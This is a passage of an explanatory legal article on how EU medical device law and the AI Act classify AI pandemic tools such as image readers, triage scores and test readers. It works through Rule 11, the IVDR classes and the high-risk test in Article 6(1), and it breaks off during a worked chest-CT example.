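# High-risk classification of AI medical systems in EU law and its application to pandemic tools

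## How the EU regulates AI in medicine, and what pandemic tools are

In European Union law, an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a medical use can fall under both the device rules and the AI Act. The device rules are the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746), which covers tests on samples from the body. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a newer, general law on AI, which the EU amended in July 2026. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A medical system is usually classified as high-risk because the device rules require an independent organisation to assess it before sale.

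Pandemic tools are software built or adapted to detect, triage, treat, forecast or manage an outbreak of infectious disease. Developers tend to write them in a hurry, with little data, and have to revise them as the disease and the patients change. Extra checks before release are therefore a greater burden for these tools than for ordinary hospital software, and undetected errors can affect more people.

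### How a medical device reaches the market

The maker of a medical device must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that the product meets the law. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE marking (the letters "CE") on the product, which it may then sell throughout the EU. No EU agency licenses devices the way the European Commission authorises many new medicines. For the least risky devices, the maker completes the whole procedure alone. For most others, it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, such as TÜV SÜD in Germany. The notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documents and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The notified body's four-digit number then appears next to the CE marking. National authorities monitor products after they go on sale and can order them withdrawn.

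Everything in this sequence depends on the product's intended purpose, which is the use the maker states in its label, instructions, technical documents and promotional material. A maker therefore cannot promise a diagnosis on its website and then rely on modest wording in the manual. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) shows that a general-purpose AI model a hospital uses for paperwork may be subject only to transparency duties, while the same model becomes regulated medical device software once it gives clinical advice about a particular patient.

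### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. Such a system runs on a machine, works with some independence from people, and infers from its input how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can affect physical or digital surroundings.

The capacity to infer is the main element of this definition. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), developers can give software this capacity by training it on data or by encoding expert knowledge from which the program draws its own conclusions. The system doesn't have to keep learning after release, so a neural network that its developer froze before sale is still an AI system.

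Software that only executes fixed rules written by people is not an AI system under the AI Act. The Commission names no specific medical product as an example, but a simple ward calculator fits the description. A nurse enters pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level, and the program looks up the points for each in a table that doctors drew up and displays the total. The device rules may well cover this medical software, but the AI Act's high-risk duties cannot apply to it because they cover only AI systems.

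The definition is less clear than that example suggests. The Commission counts early expert systems for diagnosis as AI because they draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms using specialists' knowledge. Yet in the same guidelines it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. The treatment of statistical methods is also unclear. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, such as linear and logistic regression. Many scores that predict how ill a patient will become are logistic regressions, formulas that turn a few measurements into a probability using weights that researchers fitted to hospital records. A maker could read the exclusion as covering its score. That reading seems weak, because the Commission's stated reason is that the excluded systems do not go beyond "basic data processing",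 and estimating a patient's chance of dying seems to do more than that. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

### Two laws, and two meanings of "high risk"

Under the device rules, a company that sells an AI program for reading chest X-rays must state the program's intended purpose, determine its device class, gather clinical evidence, write the technical documentation and follow up problems after sale. If the program is also a high-risk AI system, the company must also show that the training data suit the patients, that the program keeps logs, that clinicians can oversee and override it, and that it withstands errors and cyberattacks.

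The EU's legislators justify the second layer by pointing to risks specific to AI. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, they list bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, and they describe the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives, takes the same view. In joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, it explains that the device rules deal with the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address those specific to AI (MDCG, 2025).

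A single assessment can cover both laws. Under the amending law, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces under its informal name, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker follows the conformity assessment that the device rules prescribe, and the AI requirements form part of it. The maker also draws up a single set of technical documentation. The maker is the "manufacturer" under the device rules and the "provider" under the AI Act, where a hospital that uses the product is a "deployer". A patient who runs an app at home is a user under the device rules but not a deployer, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

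The phrase "high risk" causes more trouble than any of these terms, because people use it for two different things.

A product's device class determines how closely anyone outside the company examines it before sale. Medical devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, and in vitro diagnostics into class A, B, C or D, in rising order of risk.

The AI Act's high-risk label has no levels. For regulated products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions, both of which must hold. First, the AI system must itself be a regulated product or a safety component of one, meaning a part that serves to prevent or reduce danger or whose failure endangers people or property. Second, product law must require a third party to assess that product. Class IIa devices need assessment by a notified body, which is such a third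 party, so an AI system that is itself a class IIa device is high risk under the AI Act, just as a class III one is.

A product's device class determines whether its AI is labelled high-risk, but the label never raises the device class, as MDCG confirms. A product can therefore belong to the second-lowest device class and still be a high-risk AI system. The test selects products by the procedure they must go through and does not separately assess how much harm the AI could do, so it can be no more accurate than the device classes it relies on. The European Commission nevertheless maintains in its draft that only AI systems with significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights receive the label.

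A separate list in the AI Act, Annex III, makes certain uses high risk whatever product law requires. Emergency patient triage is on it.

### The main kinds of pandemic tool

Software used in outbreaks varies widely in the data it takes in and whom its output concerns, from tools that come close to diagnosing a patient to tools that never deal with individual patients.

Image readers take a chest X-ray or CT scan and return a probability of infection, or mark the affected parts of the lung and estimate how far the disease has spread. Khan and Saeed note that such algorithms typically lose accuracy when the scanners, procedures or patients differ from those in the training data. Such differences are nearly the norm in a pandemic, because the first usable images come from wherever the disease struck first and hospitals elsewhere then want the software.

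Triage and deterioration scores use vital signs, blood tests, age and existing illnesses to estimate the chance that a patient will need intensive care, or will die, within a given number of days. Staff use the result to decide whom to see first, whom to admit and whom to send home with instructions. A score that wrongly moves one patient up the queue delays another.

Symptom checkers ask members of the public questions and then advise them, for example, to stay at home, get a test or call an ambulance. They may be fixed questionnaires or chatbots built on a large language model, and only the chatbots are clearly AI systems. The obvious danger is false reassurance, and no clinician checks the advice before the user acts on it.

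Wearable detectors use a watch or ring to record heart rate, skin temperature and sleep, and flag changes from the wearer's baseline that might indicate an infection before symptoms appear. Audio detectors look for signs of infection in a recording of a cough, breath or voice. Both run on consumer hardware, and a maker can present either type as a wellness product or a medical one, so their intended purpose is especially important.

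Test-reading software interprets the result of a physical test. A phone app may photograph a rapid antigen strip and report positive, negative or invalid, and a laboratory program may report the same results from the curves a PCR machine produces. Because the test works on a sample from the body, this software tends to fall under the IVDR and its A-to-D classes.

Contact tracing apps exchange short-range radio codes between phones, estimate how near two people were and for how long, and warn the contacts of someone who later tests positive. Many need no AI. An app that applies a rule a person wrote, such as "warn after fifteen minutes within two metres", falls outside the definition for the same reason as the ward calculator. One that learns from data which encounters led to infection would probably fall within it.

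Outbreak forecasting concerns populations rather than individuals. It combines case counts, wastewater samples, travel data or news reports to predict how many infections a region will see in the coming weeks. The European Commission excludes from the definition of AI physics-based systems in which machine learning only speeds up a traditional simulation or estimates its parameters, and gives weather forecasting as an example. By analogy, a model that runs on standard epidemic equations and uses machine learning only to estimate their parameters might also be excluded, though the Commission does not discuss epidemics.

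Hospital capacity planning tools predict admissions and the demand for beds, ventilators and staff. Khan and Saeed describe such hospital workflow software as often administrative, but add that it may become clinically significant where it affects patients' care. This matters most in a crisis, when a planning aid that recommends opening another ward becomes a triage tool if it also ranks patients for the last free ventilator.

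### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to any medical device. In July 2026, the legislators postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Accounts of the AI Act written before this amendment give earlier dates that are no longer correct.

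Products already on sale get further relief. If a maker lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may not last long for software that developers must keep revising to follow a changing virus. Providers and deployers of systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the operative text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

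The device rules already apply in full to medical software, as do the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its separate transparency rules. Under the transparency rules, for example, a symptom-checking chatbot must generally make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

Developers responding to a new epidemic this winter would therefore have to follow the device rules but not the high-risk duties. If the epidemic came in the autumn of 2028, they would have to follow both for every new tool that meets the high-risk test. The remaining questions are whether nearly all new pandemic tools would meet that test and whether they should.

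## When software is a medical device and which class it gets

The device rules cover a pandemic tool only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. For software, the important purposes listed in Article 2(1) of the MDR are the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment and alleviation of disease. Much outbreak software qualifies through prediction or prognosis, because a program that only estimates how a patient will fare, without diagnosing an illness, has a medical purpose. The definition also covers investigation of a bodily process or state, and information from examining samples from the body.

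Makers and notified bodies apply this definition with the help of MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), the current revision of the document usually called MDCG 2019-11. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from it should expect its notified body to challenge this. The harm software could do, including through a malfunction, affects its class but, as MDCG stresses, has no bearing on whether it is a medical device.

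### From software to medical device

MDCG sets out five questions for makers to answer in order:

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that turns input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to another device, or does it merely drive one? If so, the device rules already cover it through that other device or as an accessory.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or simply search it?
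4. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of the kind listed in Article 2(1)?

Under the third question, an electronic record that only replaces the paper file is not a medical device, and neither is a link that shows a doctor a quarantined patient's readings without interpreting them. If the maker adds a module that analyses those readings and raises an alarm, the module is a medical device. Simple search means retrieving records that match given terms, so a search function that uses language processing to help reach a diagnosis is more than simple search.

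The fourth question excludes software that works on populations. MDCG's examples are programs that only aggregate population data, set out generic treatment pathways, or serve only epidemiological studies and registers. In its laboratory examples, a dashboard that tracks test volumes and turnaround times is not a device because it helps the laboratory, but a module that uses patients' data to identify the most critical tests and reorder the queue is a device. A laboratory with a backlog of samples in an epidemic might want both from the same supplier.

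Article 2(1) itself contains no such condition. It covers use for human beings, including for prevention, and a regional forecast of infections arguably helps to prevent disease. MDCG's reading is sensible because the device rules centre on evidence of benefit and harm to patients, but the exclusion of population software is based more on guidance than on the wording of the law.

Many products combine medical and non-medical functions. MDCG allows the maker to divide such a product into modules, so that the device rules apply only to those with a medical purpose. The maker must mark the boundaries clearly and show that the other modules do not interfere with the medical ones. It can't exclude a non-medical function from the device rules if a medical function needs it to work.

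### Rule 11

If software is a medical device under the MDR, its maker determines its class using the 22 rules in Annex VIII. Rule 11 deals specifically with software. The European Commission has proposed changes to it, but the version in force has three branches.

The first covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decisions may cause a serious deterioration of a person's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's health.

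The second branch covers software that monitors physiological processes. Such software is also class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. MDCG counts breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, blood gases and body temperature among the vital parameters. Software for continuous surveillance in intensive care is therefore class IIb, while software that takes the same readings at a routine check-up or at home is class IIa. MDCG treats this branch as a special rule for products that only monitor, because most monitoring software also informs decisions and so falls under the first branch.

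All other software is class I.

Two general provisions of Annex VIII can raise the software's class. Software that drives hardware cannot have a lower class than the hardware, and where several rules apply, the strictest prevails. MDCG gives the example of a program that controls a laser scanner and analyses its images for melanoma. The scanner is class IIa, but MDCG puts the program in class III because it informs a cancer diagnosis.

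Very little diagnostic software stays in class I, because the first branch nearly repeats the definition of a device. A program becomes a medical device by helping someone diagnose, predict or treat disease, which almost always means providing information for a decision about diagnosis or treatment. MDCG says that medical device software in general provides such information, so the first branch applies even to a program that only estimates the risk of developing a disease later. Its examples of class I software are an app that helps users conceive by calculating their fertile days and one that turns symbols into speech for people who cannot talk, neither of which diagnoses disease.

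The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, argues that some software does belong in class I because diagnosis and treatment are normally a physician's task. This argument supports class I for products that patients use for comfort or support, but only weakly for a tool that tells anyone whether they have an infection.

Directive 93/42/EEC, which the MDR replaced in May 2021, was much more lenient and had no rule for software. Makers classed stand-alone programs under the general rules for powered devices. Those rules put diagnostic products in class IIa mainly if they sent energy into the body, imaged radioactive drugs inside it, or allowed direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital processes. Other powered devices were class I, so many makers of decision-support programs could declare conformity themselves, with no notified body involved. According to MDCG, the rules changed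 because software seldom puts energy or substances into a patient. Its danger comes from wrong, incomplete or late information, which the old rules for powered devices did not address.

The Johner Institute warns that Rule 11 could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate. Citeline's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’* reports, despite its headline, heavy criticism of the rule's wording from device makers and companies new to device law.

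### The dispute over severity

Much of the difficulty comes from the words "may cause". Read literally, they would put a great deal of software in class III, because Rule 11 sets no minimum likelihood and almost any wrong diagnosis may kill someone, as when an app mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. But a maker can argue that the software is one of several inputs to a doctor's decision, and that a death would therefore result from the doctor's judgement.

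The MDCG reserves the higher classes for software whose errors are reasonably likely to lead to decisions with such consequences, so far-fetched chains of events do not count. It also gives manufacturers a table based on the patient's condition and how much the software's information matters to the decision. The table is adapted from one by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators.

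| State of the patient | Information serves to treat or diagnose | Information drives clinical management | Information only informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the nine cells give class IIa and none gives class I. This fits the observation in *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare* (Ratkevičiūtė and Aliukonis, 2025) that most AI medical devices will be class IIa. However, the table doesn't show how many products fall in each cell, and diagnostic software for a dangerous infection will tend towards the upper left.

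MDCG gives examples of how to use the table. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images, so that doctors can choose a treatment, is class III. An app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and guides a physician towards a diagnosis is class IIb, and so is software that diagnoses depression by scoring symptoms. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a particular patient is class IIa, because it only informs the oncologist.

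The last example is hard to reconcile with the wording of Rule 11. Cancer is a critical disease, and the wrong chemotherapy may well cause death, so a literal reading puts the program in class III. The table puts it in class IIa based on how far the doctor relies on the program, which Rule 11 does not mention. This makes the rule workable and probably reflects the risk better than the literal reading does. But MDCG describes the table as illustrative, and a maker that relies on it to justify a lower class cannot be sure that a court would agree.

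The key terms "serious deterioration" and "surgical intervention" also remain vague. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*, MDCG promised further guidance on them in 2019, but its 2025 revision only notes that the MDR uses them elsewhere, including in the provisions on incident reporting and clinical investigations. MDCG updated its general guidance on device classes in April 2026, but Rule 11 is not among the main rules affected (8, 10, 12, 16 and 22) listed in NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026).

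It is also unclear whether Rule 11 covers harm to people whom a patient infects. If a program wrongly clears someone who has a dangerous virus, the people they infect may die. The rule refers to the health of "a person", not of the patient, so its wording is broad enough to include them. That reading would put many infection detectors in the higher classes. MDCG's examples all concern harm to the patient, and it does not address harm to others.

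### A chest-CT reader, classed twice

Suppose a company trains a program on chest CT scans from the first hospitals to treat patients with a new respiratory virus. For each scan, the program returns a probability of infection and the share of the lung that looks diseased. It is a medical device because it analyses data for the benefit of the individual patient and its purpose is diagnosis. It falls under the MDR, and hence Rule 11, because it analyses images of the body rather than samples taken from it.

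The company first sells the program as a second opinion. The instructions tell radiologists to read the scan themselves, record a finding, and only then open the program's result. Because they use that result to make a diagnosis, the program is at least class IIa.

Whether the program stays in that class depends on the disease and on how much the result influences the diagnosis. If the intended patients are seriously but not critically ill, and the program guides the radiologist without settling the diagnosis, it falls in class IIa under the table. If many of them could die without prompt treatment, the same degree of guidance puts it in class IIb, like the heartbeat app. The company could still argue for class IIa by saying that a second opinion merely informs the radiologist, but this is awkward because the program is worth buying only if it sometimes changes radiologists' findings.

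The radiologist's presence does not lower the class by itself either. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24*, a consultancy's commentary on the general classification guidance, argues that human review must be credible in the intended use, including the time available to intervene. A radiologist who can check the program's work on twenty scans a day may end up approving whatever it reports when there are two hundred a day at the peak of an epidemic.

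The company then offers the same program to hospitals whose intensive care units are full, with new instructions stating that the score determines who receives a bed. The patients are now critical and the output determines their treatment, so the table gives class III. The wording of Rule 11 also gives class III, since a patient whom the program scores wrongly may die for lack of a ventilator. The case closely resembles MDCG's stroke example, in which software also analyses an image and the result determines treatment in an emergency.

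The company might claim instead that the program ranks patients and an intensive care doctor decides. In the table, ranking could count as driving clinical management, which would lower the class to IIb. A notified body would ask how the doctor is supposed to depart from the ranking when there are nine candidates for one free bed. If the instructions give no other basis for choosing, class III remains the better answer.

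These versions have the same code, so the company's statements alone move the product from class IIa or IIb to class III. If a hospital buys the second-opinion version and uses it to ration beds, the product keeps its original class, although the company must consider foreseeable misuse when it assesses the risks. No version that detects the infection or predicts its course is in class I.

### When the software reads a sample

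A program that reads a swab test result falls under the IVDR because it is used in examining a specimen (the mucus on the swab).

A recording of a cough contains no material from the body, so software that infers an infection from it comes under the MDR and its Rule 11. MDCG's examples of medical device software include a similar case, a program that adds dementia detection to an ordinary voice recorder. Two apps on the same phone may therefore both check whether the user is infected but be classified under different laws.

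When software uses both kinds of data, MDCG bases the choice of regulation on which source substantially drives the intended purpose. A score that uses breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level to warn of deterioration stays under the MDR even if users can add laboratory results. A program that estimates the risk of Down's syndrome from blood markers and an ultrasound measurement falls under the IVDR because the blood markers are decisive.

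The IVDR has seven class rules, and the highest applicable class governs. Four matter most in an outbreak:

- Under Rule 1, a test is class D if it shows whether someone carries, or has been exposed to, a transmissible agent whose disease threatens life and whose risk of spreading is high or suspected to be high. Busch, Kather and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare*, name Ebola as an example.
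- Under Rule 3, a test for an infectious agent is class C if there is a significant risk that a wrong result would cause death or severe disability to the person tested or their offspring. The same class applies to tests of infection or immune status where a wrong result could lead to a life-threatening decision about treatment.
- Under Rule 4, most self-tests are class C, unless Rule 1 puts them in class D.
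- Under Rule 6, any test that the other rules do not cover is class B.

The class of software that interprets a result depends on the information the software provides. MDCG places a program that interprets HIV antibody tests in class D, the highest class. Software that only operates an analyser takes the analyser's class, which may be A, the lowest.

Rule 1 of the IVDR explicitly considers how contagious a disease is, but Rule 11 of the MDR does not. An app that reads antigen strips for a deadly, fast-spreading virus is therefore class D. The manufacturer of an app that listens for the same virus in a cough could use the MDCG's table to argue for class IIa, if the app only informs a doctor. The cough app may well be less accurate, so the difference in class is hard to justify by risk.

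### How SARS-CoV-2 tests moved from class D to class B

Under the older directive on in vitro diagnostics, 98/79/EC, makers needed a notified body only for self-tests and for tests on a short list, such as those for HIV and hepatitis. SARS-CoV-2 was not on the list, so in 2020 the maker of a laboratory test for it could declare conformity without a notified body.

MDCG named SARS-CoV-2 as an example of a class D agent under the IVDR, which began to apply in May 2022. By 2024, MDCG doubted that this was still right and asked an expert panel, whose answer appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Advice from the Medical Device Expert Panels* (2024).

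The panel assessed Rule 1's two conditions separately. It had no doubt that the risk of spread remained high. It suggested a basic reproduction number above 1 as the threshold, meaning that each infected person in a population without immunity infects more than one other on average. On severity, it found that the virus had caused a life-threatening disease but for the present no longer did so in the general population. Deaths had fallen dramatically after May 2022, which the panel attributed to the milder Omicron variant and immunity from vaccines and past infections. Severe illness had become rare except in older people and those with weak immunity or other diseases. Because Rule 1 requires both conditions and the second was no longer met, the case for class D failed.

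That left class C. The panel judged that a wrong result would seldom cause death or severe disability. It accepted that a missed infection could delay treatment for a pregnant or otherwise vulnerable patient, but considered the overall risk low. Tests for neutralising antibodies, which block the virus from entering cells, are not used in routine care, so an error in one would hardly affect treatment.

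In March 2025, MDCG changed its guidance to put self-tests for SARS-CoV-2 in class C and all other tests for it in class B, according to MedTech Europe's *The Medical Device Coordination Group In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Classification Guidance* (2025). Tests for the original SARS virus and emerging strains remain subject to the class D criteria. MDCG revised the guidance again in September 2026, but the changes concern laboratory control materials, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-16*, so the 2025 classes still stand.

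An unchanged program that reads laboratory tests for this virus thus dropped two classes because the epidemic changed. Its class could rise again. Team-NB (2024), the European association of notified bodies, notes that MDCG may update its list of high-risk agents if a new pandemic strain appears, and that makers would then have to reclassify their tests. The move to class B also frees makers from the common specifications, the EU's detailed performance requirements for such high-risk tests.

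At the start of a new epidemic, the maker of a test reader may not know which class applies. Rule 1 accepts a suspected high risk of spread but makes no similar allowance for doubt about severity. The panel proposed judging the severity of a highly transmissible agent by excess deaths, and that of a less transmissible one by the share of infected people who die. Neither figure is reliable in the first weeks, when the deaths have yet to occur and nobody has counted the mild cases.

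## How the device class makes an AI system high risk

The AI Act's high-risk label for the AI in a test reader depends on whether the IVDR requires a notified body for the reader. The IVDR requires one for classes B, C and D, so a maker that doesn't yet know which of these three classes its reader belongs in can still predict how the AI Act will treat the AI.

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third party to assess the product. The MDR and the IVDR are in Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly. MDCG does not regard a regional forecast of infections as a medical device, so the forecast fails the first condition even if a government relies on it to close schools.

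### The product itself, or part of one

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system is itself the product if its maker markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and one of the Annex I laws regulates it directly. Medical device software that uses AI will normally meet these conditions. It can be high risk whether it is delivered as a boxed product, an add-on, an update or a remote service.

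AI that is part of a larger device, rather than the device itself, meets the first condition only if it is a safety component. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, gives an example of each. Software that analyses scans to detect disease is the device itself, while AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump is a safety component of the pump. AI that adjusts the air pressure in a ventilator during an epidemic would also be a safety component, because a wrong setting can injure the patient's lungs.

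### When a third party must assess the product

Whether an AI system meets the second condition depends on its device class. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, shows which classes lead to the high-risk label, as follows. The last column assumes that the AI also meets the first condition.

| Product under the device rules | Notified body involved? | AI high risk under Article 6(1)? |
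|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products (no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses) | Yes, except some in class I | Yes, with the same exception |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
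| Device that a health institution makes and uses only in-house | No | No |

For the special cases in class I, the MDR limits the notified body's work to the feature that makes the product special, such as sterility or the accuracy of a measurement. The notified body's involvement is enough to make an AI system high risk, even though it may have no reason to look at the algorithm. This seldom matters for stand-alone software, which cannot be sterile or a surgical instrument. If the software takes measurements to help with a diagnosis, Rule 11 already puts it in class IIa or higher.

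Class A matters more to laboratories. AI that only operates a non-sterile class A analyser is not high risk under Article 6(1). Software that interprets the result falls in class B or above and is high risk. In-house devices avoid high-risk classification only if the institution meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR, and MDCG notes that other parts of the AI Act, including its bans, still apply to them.

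An AI system's high-risk status depends on the device class and has no effect on it. When MDCG moved laboratory tests for SARS-CoV-2 from class D to class B, the AI in a program that reads them remained high risk. If the tests were moved to class A, the AI would no longer be high risk, even with no change to the AI Act or the program.

The class also still determines how many devices' technical documentation the notified body must assess before it issues a certificate. For class IIa and class B products, it must assess the documentation of at least one representative device in each category. For class IIb and class C, it must do so for at least one in each generic device group, a narrower grouping. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also govern the AI part of the assessment. A company with several class IIa programs could therefore put a high-risk AI system on sale before the notified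 body has reviewed that program's documentation.

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, a notified body that already assesses devices under the device rules can also assess their AI, provided that the authorities have checked it against certain AI Act requirements for notified bodies. These bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Act's duties for medical devices begin.

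### What changed in July 2026

Before the amendment, Article 3(14) of the AI Act defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was. In recital 7 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council state that this gap could lead to more systems being classified as high risk than the risks justified. They kept both halves of the definition and added that a part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property.

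They also inserted three paragraphs into Article 6:

- Paragraph 1a excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c disregards third-party assessments that a law requires solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference.

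A maker has considerable control over the first half of the definition, because it states the intended purpose, but much less over the second half, which depends on how the product behaves when something goes wrong. For example, a ventilator might have two AI features. One detects that a tube has come loose and sounds an alarm, so it has a safety function. The other learns how each nurse likes the screen arranged, and paragraph 1a keeps it out of the class unless it could, for instance, hide an alarm.

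The European Commission draws a similar distinction for household gas appliances in its draft. AI that tunes combustion to save fuel is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, whatever the maker intended. AI that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

Paragraph 1b withdraws much of the relief that paragraph 1a appears to grant. AI that only arranges the layout of a screen hardly met the old definition either, so the amendment seems to clarify the concept more than narrow it. Manufacturers still benefit somewhat, because they can now cite a provision where they previously had to argue the point.

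Paragraph 1c could help the makers of wearables. A smartwatch contains a radio transmitter, and EU law on radio equipment sometimes requires a third party to check its use of the spectrum. Under paragraph 1c, that check no longer counts toward making the watch's AI high risk. But if the maker claims that the watch detects infections, the medical device rules require a notified body to assess it because of risks to health, and paragraph 1c does not cover that assessment.

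### Why stand-alone software gains little

The new definition of "safety component" barely helps companies that sell diagnostic software. An AI system can meet the first condition in Article 6(1) either as a safety component or as a product in itself, and the legislators narrowed only the safety component alternative. Software that is itself a medical device meets the condition as a product, so paragraph 1a is irrelevant whether or not the software is also a safety component.

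The product would still be high risk if the company argued that the medical device is the whole program, including the image viewer, the patient list and the report generator, and that the neural network is only a component. The argument would only bring the product under the part of the test that the legislators narrowed. The European Commission counts false negatives, false positives and drift (a gradual change in performance) among the failures that can make AI a safety component. If a network produces the medical result, those failures can harm the patient, and paragraph 1b applies.

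The argument is stronger when the AI is peripheral to a program. For example, a diagnostic program might apply fixed rules written by doctors and use AI only to suggest which windows to open on the screen. The program would still be a class IIa device, but its AI would arguably be a harmless component and so not high risk.

The amendment therefore favours equipment manufacturers over software companies. A ventilator maker can keep an AI feature out of the high-risk class by showing that the feature endangers nobody. The maker of a stand-alone class IIa program cannot make an equivalent argument, even if the program's errors would have only mild consequences.

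### What the Commission's draft guidelines add

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. The draft lists medical devices and in vitro diagnostics among the regulated products, but its examples for Article 6(1) come from machinery, lifts, vehicles, farm equipment, toys and home appliances. Lölfing also notes in Eglovitch's article that the guidelines do not specify types of device. The Commission's general web page on the law, *AI Act*, does give a medical example, citing AI in robot-assisted surgery as a safety component. The Commission also leaves room for more detailed guidance on individual sectors.

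Some manufacturers can choose how their products are assessed. Under the EU's toy safety law, for example, some may assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. It was unclear whether a manufacturer could avoid the high-risk label by choosing self-assessment.

In the European Commission's view, an AI product can be high risk even if its manufacturer assesses it under compulsory harmonised standards. What matters is whether the law subjects the product to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, and the Commission counts this kind of self-assessment as such scrutiny. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), calls this reading expansive and notes that it covers more products than the plain wording of Article 6(1)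 suggests. The firm advises companies that thought their products were out of scope to check again.

The Commission's reading stretches the wording of Article 6(1), which refers to third-party assessment and not to scrutiny in general. However, the law as amended in July supports it. Under the new Article 43(3), high-risk classification does not remove a manufacturer's choice of procedure, and recital 20 states that Article 6(1) does not automatically require every product with high-risk AI to go through a notified body. Both provisions make sense only if a product can be high risk even when its manufacturer alone assesses it.

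A maker that chooses self-assessment must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

This question matters little for medical devices, because the maker's choice of standards does not affect whether a notified body is needed. Class IIa software needs one, and makers of ordinary class I software may assess it themselves whether or not they apply harmonised standards. Ordinary class I software is therefore outside Article 6(1) even on the Commission's broad reading.

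The general part of the draft may matter more to companies that offer chatbots. If a company presents an AI system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if advertising promotes it. For example, a company whose advertisement shows a parent asking its chatbot about a child's fever probably could not rely on terms that rule out medical advice.

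It is less clear how far the Commission's broad approach to intended purpose extends to Article 6(1). The Commission also says that Article 6(1) does not bring new products under the device rules. If a general chatbot has no medical purpose under the MDR, it is not a medical device and needs no notified body, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. That approach would then matter mainly for the uses in Annex III.

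The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, after a one-month extension, and the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software. The draft will need some updating because it quotes the definition of a safety component from before the July amendment. The change should be small, since the Commission's explanation of a safety function is nearly the one that the legislators adopted. The final guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities will probably start from them.

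### The chest-CT reader under Article 6(1)

The company's CT program learned from earlier scans how to estimate the probability of infection, so it is an AI system. The company sells it separately for diagnosis, and the MDR regulates it directly. The program is therefore itself the product and meets the first condition.

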